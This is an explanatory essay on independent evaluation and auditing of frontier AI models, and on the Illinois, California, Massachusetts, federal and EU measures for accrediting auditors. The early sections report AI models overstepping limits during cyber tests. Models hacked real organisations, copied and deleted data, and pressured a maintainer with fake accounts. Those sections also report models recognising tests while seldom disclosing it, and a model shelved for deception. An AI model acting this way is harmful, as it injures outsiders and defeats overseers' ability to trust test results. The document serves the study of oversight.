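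A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. A model often performs better if it can reason for longer before it answers. With access to a web browser or a command line, it can do things that an evaluator of the bare model could not have observed. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed version without telling anyone, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated results.

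A developer may continue to improve a model after an evaluator has finished pre-release tests. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a blog post from May 2026, reports a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that UK AISI first tested and the final version.

Customers who use a model over the internet cannot see its files, so they cannot check the files' fingerprint the way election officials can with voting software. Outsiders can instead send the same questions at intervals and look for statistical changes in the answers. Brundage and colleagues mention one such project, stampr-AI. This method can show that something has changed, but someone would then have to find out whether the change matters for safety.

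### When the test itself does harm

Unlike a smoke alarm test, a test of an AI agent's hacking skills can harm outsiders if the test environment has a security gap.

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts. Assembling transcripts for METR's outside investigation led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

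In its September account, Anthropic says that one contractor had built all the exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
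- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but it withdrew that judgment in September. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic says its testing before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

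The company also points out that the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not hide their actions or coordinate with each other. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack and further safeguards apply. That seems reasonable for the average customer, but less so for companies that let agents work for many hours with broad permissions.

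UK AISI had a similar accident in July. It had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute has since improved its containment and monitoring.

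Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without these safeguards. This is sensible after two accidents in other organisations' test environments, but it also gives the developer more say in who may test its models. In other industries, accreditation bodies make that judgment.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can often recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness or test recognition. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about real use, as it did with Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests. Less often, a model wrongly describes a real situation as a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

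UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

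The 96% figure is the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or acted on that conclusion. The figure also comes from a single test, and none of the runs were real work. Determining whether the model can tell tests from real work would also require knowing how often it raises the possibility during real work.

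Suppose that half of all runs are tests, and that the model suspects a test in 96% of them. If it also suspected one in 90% of ordinary tasks (an invented figure), a suspicion would be correct only

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

of the time, little better than a coin toss. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would then behave well almost everywhere. If it suspected a test in only 5% of ordinary tasks, its suspicions would be correct about 95% of the time, and an evaluator would have much more reason to worry.

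A model may recognise a test without disclosing this in its output, so a low rate of disclosure would not be reassuring. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

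Anthropic has tried to look past the written reasoning by reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. That estimate matters more than the percentage of transcripts, and an evaluator could make it by comparing a model's behaviour on the same tasks with and without signs of a test.

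An evaluation may understate or overstate the harm a model would do in real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. But a model may also take more risks in a test because nothing seems to be at stake. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The results may therefore overstate the harm those models would do in reality.

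In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

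Harmless behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety now that models can recognise tests. Harmful behaviour still counts against a model, because the same mistaken reasoning could occur in real use. Evaluators can partly compensate by examining a model's internal activity and studying records of real use, but most lack the access to do either.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

Tests can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.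 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

OpenAI made a real sacrifice by cancelling a flagship release while in close competition with Anthropic and Google, which is good evidence that a developer's safety tests are not always a formality. It is hard to think of a similar decision by Boeing's managers during the certification of the 737 MAX. The cancellation was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, though, since customers do not want an agent that misleads them or exceeds its instructions. A developer would have less commercial reason to cancel a release over a fault that endangered outsiders but pleased customers.

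The tests were also internal. OpenAI designed them, set the standard and decided what to do when the model failed to meet it. METR or UK AISI might have found the same faults with enough time and access. However, their agreements with developers let them report a problem but not hold back a release.

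## Laws and proposals for accrediting AI auditors

External evaluation of AI models now depends on developers' goodwill, and lawmakers in the United States and Europe are trying to give it a legal basis. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028. California will regulate AI auditors but will not require developers to hire one. The EU relies on a voluntary code that already calls for outside evaluations. The most ambitious American proposals were still unfinished in early December 2026.

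### Where each measure stands

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2028 these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including whether they have followed their own published safety framework. A company could therefore pass the audit by following an undemanding framework.

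California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. The first, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one. The second, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors from selling "covered" AI audits from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test that only measures what a model can do may fall outside the definition.

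The Massachusetts Senate went further on 24 July by passing an economic development bill that would require outside evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version has no such provision and that negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July. The bill will fail unless the chambers agree on and pass a final text by 5 January 2027.

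The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in the House in July. It would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed private verifiers, according to the tracking site BillTrack50. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

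Anthropic has circulated a rival federal draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no member of Congress has introduced the draft and that Anthropic has said it will revise part of it.

In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 calls for outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign have a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

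### Five questions

The table compares these designs with the proposals of Brundage and colleagues (January 2026). The Massachusetts row follows the amendment in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), dated the day before the vote.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What access | What triggers reassessment | Who audits the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | The company | The company, at reasonable rates | No guarantee | Nothing | A state agency; for accountants, mainly their own board |
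| Massachusetts Senate | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding | Unredacted reports, the most capable models, answers to questions | A new risk report, and at least every 120 days | The attorney general, who sets standards and explores licensing |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Probably the developer | "Sufficient access" in the June draft | Continuing assessment | The federal government, which can revoke licences |
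| Anthropic's draft | Probably the developer | The developer may | Evaluation covers models and company practices | Periodic evaluation | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| EU code | The developer | Left open | Adequate access, information and time | A new model that is not "similarly safe" | No accreditation; the Commission can question the evaluation |
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, on standard terms | The developer at first, with alternatives to follow | More at each assurance level | A key assumption fails | A dedicated overseer |

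### Choosing and paying

None of these measures assigns auditors at random, as the Gujarat experiment did. SB 813, the Massachusetts amendment and Anthropic's draft all forbid payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator that writes a harsh report can still lose the next contract.

A rule that requires frequent evaluations to keep findings up to date can give evaluators more reason to soften those findings, unless it also stops developers from changing evaluators at will. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 per assessment (an invented figure). Losing a client that needs one assessment a year would cost the evaluator $500,000 in annual revenue, while losing a client that needs one every 120 days would cost it about $1.5 million.

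The Massachusetts amendment comes closest to replacing the auditee-pays model. If the legislature appropriates money for it, the attorney general must provide public money or arrange a common fund. Developers may pay evaluators directly only while no other source exists. Before each engagement, evaluators would also have to tell the attorney general how they are funded and what other work they have recently done for the developer. But the developer would still pick the evaluator and could keep choosing a lenient one, a risk Duflo and colleagues warned about.

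Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to developers paying evaluators directly. One possibility is a levy on all frontier developers, which an independent body would use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. A developer that disliked its evaluator would still have to pay the levy. Deciding who runs the fund would be difficult, since developers would have an interest in controlling it.

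AB 1405 bars an individual from negotiating for a job with the audited company during the audit, and from auditing work for which they had material responsibility there in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law dropped that ban, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

A long ban would be hard on a small field. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing California's frontier AI law, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These job changes show how easily the same experts move between advising on the rules, applying them and working for the companies that must follow them, but they are not a sign of misconduct.

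Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. AEF-1 is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. It could still help small evaluators negotiate with developers, because a developer cannot get weaker terms by switching evaluators if they all insist on the same ones.

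### Access and the four assurance levels

The Massachusetts amendment would give evaluators a right to the materials they reasonably need and to reasonable answers from the developer. The developer could require them to read documents on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits protect secrets but leave an evaluator with little evidence if the developer later disputes a finding.

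Neither California law guarantees auditors access. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, so readers can give less weight to an audit based on limited evidence or access. However, the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, so other readers depend on the company to share it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit justifies:

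- **Level 1** is an examination of particular systems over a limited time, and corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. The auditor takes less on trust.
- **Level 3** requires much stronger checks on the company's own account, over a longer period.
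- **Level 4** is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

The paper recommends Level 1 as the starting point for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels need methods that do not yet exist in usable form, such as reliable ways to verify which model a company is running.

Unlike an EAL for a security product, an AI Assurance Level reflects how well the auditor could have detected deception by the company. PIP's auditors would have scored poorly. Like a high EAL, a high AI Assurance Level could still mislead buyers into thinking a product is safe, because it describes how thorough the audit was, and a thorough audit can conclude that a model is dangerous.

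### What counts as a change

A calendar is the simplest trigger, but it can miss short-lived versions. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was fully in service for about four days in April 2025. An evaluator who examined the current model on one random day in every 120 would have had about a

4 / 120 ≈ 3%

chance of seeing it. With one random day a year, the chance would have been about 1%. Illinois requires a new transparency report before a developer deploys a substantially modified model, but the audit itself stays yearly.

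The EU code ties outside evaluation to the model. Before a developer releases a new model, it must have qualified outsiders evaluate each systemic risk unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed a full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if

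1. the ways in which it could cause the harm are not materially different;
2. it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
3. the developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

This test saves evaluators from repeating their work on every minor release. Its weakness is that the developer applies it first, just as a carmaker is the first to assess its own software updates. The second condition also relies on short benchmarks to reveal what matters, and OpenAI's release tests did not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy.

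The code's second exemption applies to a developer that searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The developer may then go ahead with internal evaluations, but must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, although a developer that offers them poor terms is more likely to find none and so qualify.

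Brundage and colleagues propose stating each conclusion with the assumptions it depends on. An auditor might conclude that a model gives little help to a novice planning a cyberattack, assuming the model has no command line and a certain filter is running. If the developer later lets customers use the model with a command line, the conclusion lapses until someone rechecks it. Other conclusions, such as those about how the company protects its model files, could remain valid.

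This is more precise than a fixed schedule and avoids retesting everything, but someone has to notice when an assumption fails. If the developer switches off the filter, the public will keep relying on a lapsed conclusion unless the developer reports the change or the auditor can monitor for it.

### Who audits the auditor

SB 813 requires California's agency to develop procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's designation, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding. AB 1405 is closer to a business register, because auditors submit a description of their procedures but do not have to pass an examination before they start. People can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

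Under AB 1405, licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest and internal controls, but much less with testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of an evaluation.

Supervision also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered (an invented number) and their fees had to cover $5 million a year, each would owe $100,000 annually. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a new evaluator with ten employees might not be able to.

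Anthropic's draft has the lightest supervision of auditors. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators would certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

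Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee AI auditors and check the quality of their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this for financial auditing. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies, and it reviews samples of their audits. An AI equivalent would need staff who can repeat difficult model evaluations, and they would come from the same small pool as the auditors.

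### After a bad report

An auditor's finding may have no legal effect on a release. In Massachusetts, evaluators would publish their reports, but the state could not use them to halt AI development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The published reports can still matter to customers, insurers and courts.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators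 would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court.

Critics quoted by Hashim object that the court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but is not told to weigh the harm of leaving it available. One argument for involving a court is that a government could otherwise use an emergency power against a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks this fear shaped the draft, because the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny.

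Both federal texts would also override state laws on frontier AI, so if Congress passed either, it could eliminate much of what Illinois and Massachusetts require. Anthropic nevertheless supports the Massachusetts provision, which is consistent with its stated view that states should act while there is no federal standard.

### Public testers or competing private auditors

Some people want governments to test the most dangerous capabilities themselves. Officials can use classified weapons information that private auditors may never see, and they do not depend on developers for business. New York is moving in this direction, and its state research centre will test models itself, according to *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026).

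Supporters of private auditors reply that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. A shortage of reviewers has led to a queue at NIST's small programme for cryptographic modules. A public tester can also come under political pressure, and if it is the only tester, there may be nobody else to catch what its methods miss.

Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, favours licensed verifiers that compete to improve their methods and lose their licences if their work fails in practice. Policy Gradients, a blog of the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In such a market, the government sets the goal, such as adequate control of catastrophic risk, and private regulators compete over how to reach it.

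Competition improves quality only if someone can tell good work from bad. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years without a visible failure. The government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and would need capable testers of its own. A combined system therefore looks more promising than purely public or purely private testing. Public bodies could test for weapons-related capabilities and recheck samples of private work, while licensed auditors did the more numerous reviews of company practices. The AI Act already allows something similar, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts.

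### Are audit mandates premature?

Business groups argue that lawmakers should not require audits before there are agreed standards and enough qualified auditors, because a rushed audit could cost a lot and reveal little, or give the public false confidence. OpenAI told lawmakers that the reviews in the Massachusetts provision would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear, Ryan reports. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. Google also opposes the provision, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* names the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project among the provision's supporters.

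The timetable in the Massachusetts amendment supports the business groups. Audits and evaluations could begin as early as 1 January 2027, before the legislature's deadline for passing the bill. The attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to produce the plan for evaluators' qualifications, so the first evaluations could take place before those qualifications were settled.

The shortage of people is less of an obstacle if the mandate covers only a few developers. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten developers each need three evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes five people eight weeks. That is 1,200 person-weeks, or about 27 full-time employees working 45 weeks a year. Even if each evaluation needed three times as many people, the total would be around 80, fewer than UK AISI's technical staff. The shortage would be a bigger obstacle if the mandate covered every company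 that uses AI to screen job applicants.

Supporters of mandates add that auditors and standards will not appear without demand, because few firms train staff for work that nobody has to buy. Illinois's start date of 2028 gives these firms some time to prepare. A law could also begin with modest audits and raise the required assurance level as methods improve.

### Audits as protection for the company

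Some civil-society groups worry that audits will protect companies more than the people their products harm. A company can commission a narrow audit, publish a favourable summary and cite it when someone sues. The first versions of SB 813, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made this easier by requiring courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model held certification from a designated private body when the harm occurred. An injured person could have challenged the presumption, but would have needed evidence about the model, most of which the developer holds.

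The argument for the presumption was that a voluntary system needs a reward. Without a legal benefit, a developer may see little reason to pay outsiders to find faults that a plaintiff's lawyer could later use. But the reward would favor careful companies only if certifiers were strict, since lenient ones would certify careless companies too.

The enacted law drops the presumption. An audit under a recognised standard is now relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit, so a court can ask what the auditor examined, who paid for it and whether the model changed afterwards. This answers much of the critics' concern, but it leaves California with a voluntary scheme that companies have less reason to join.
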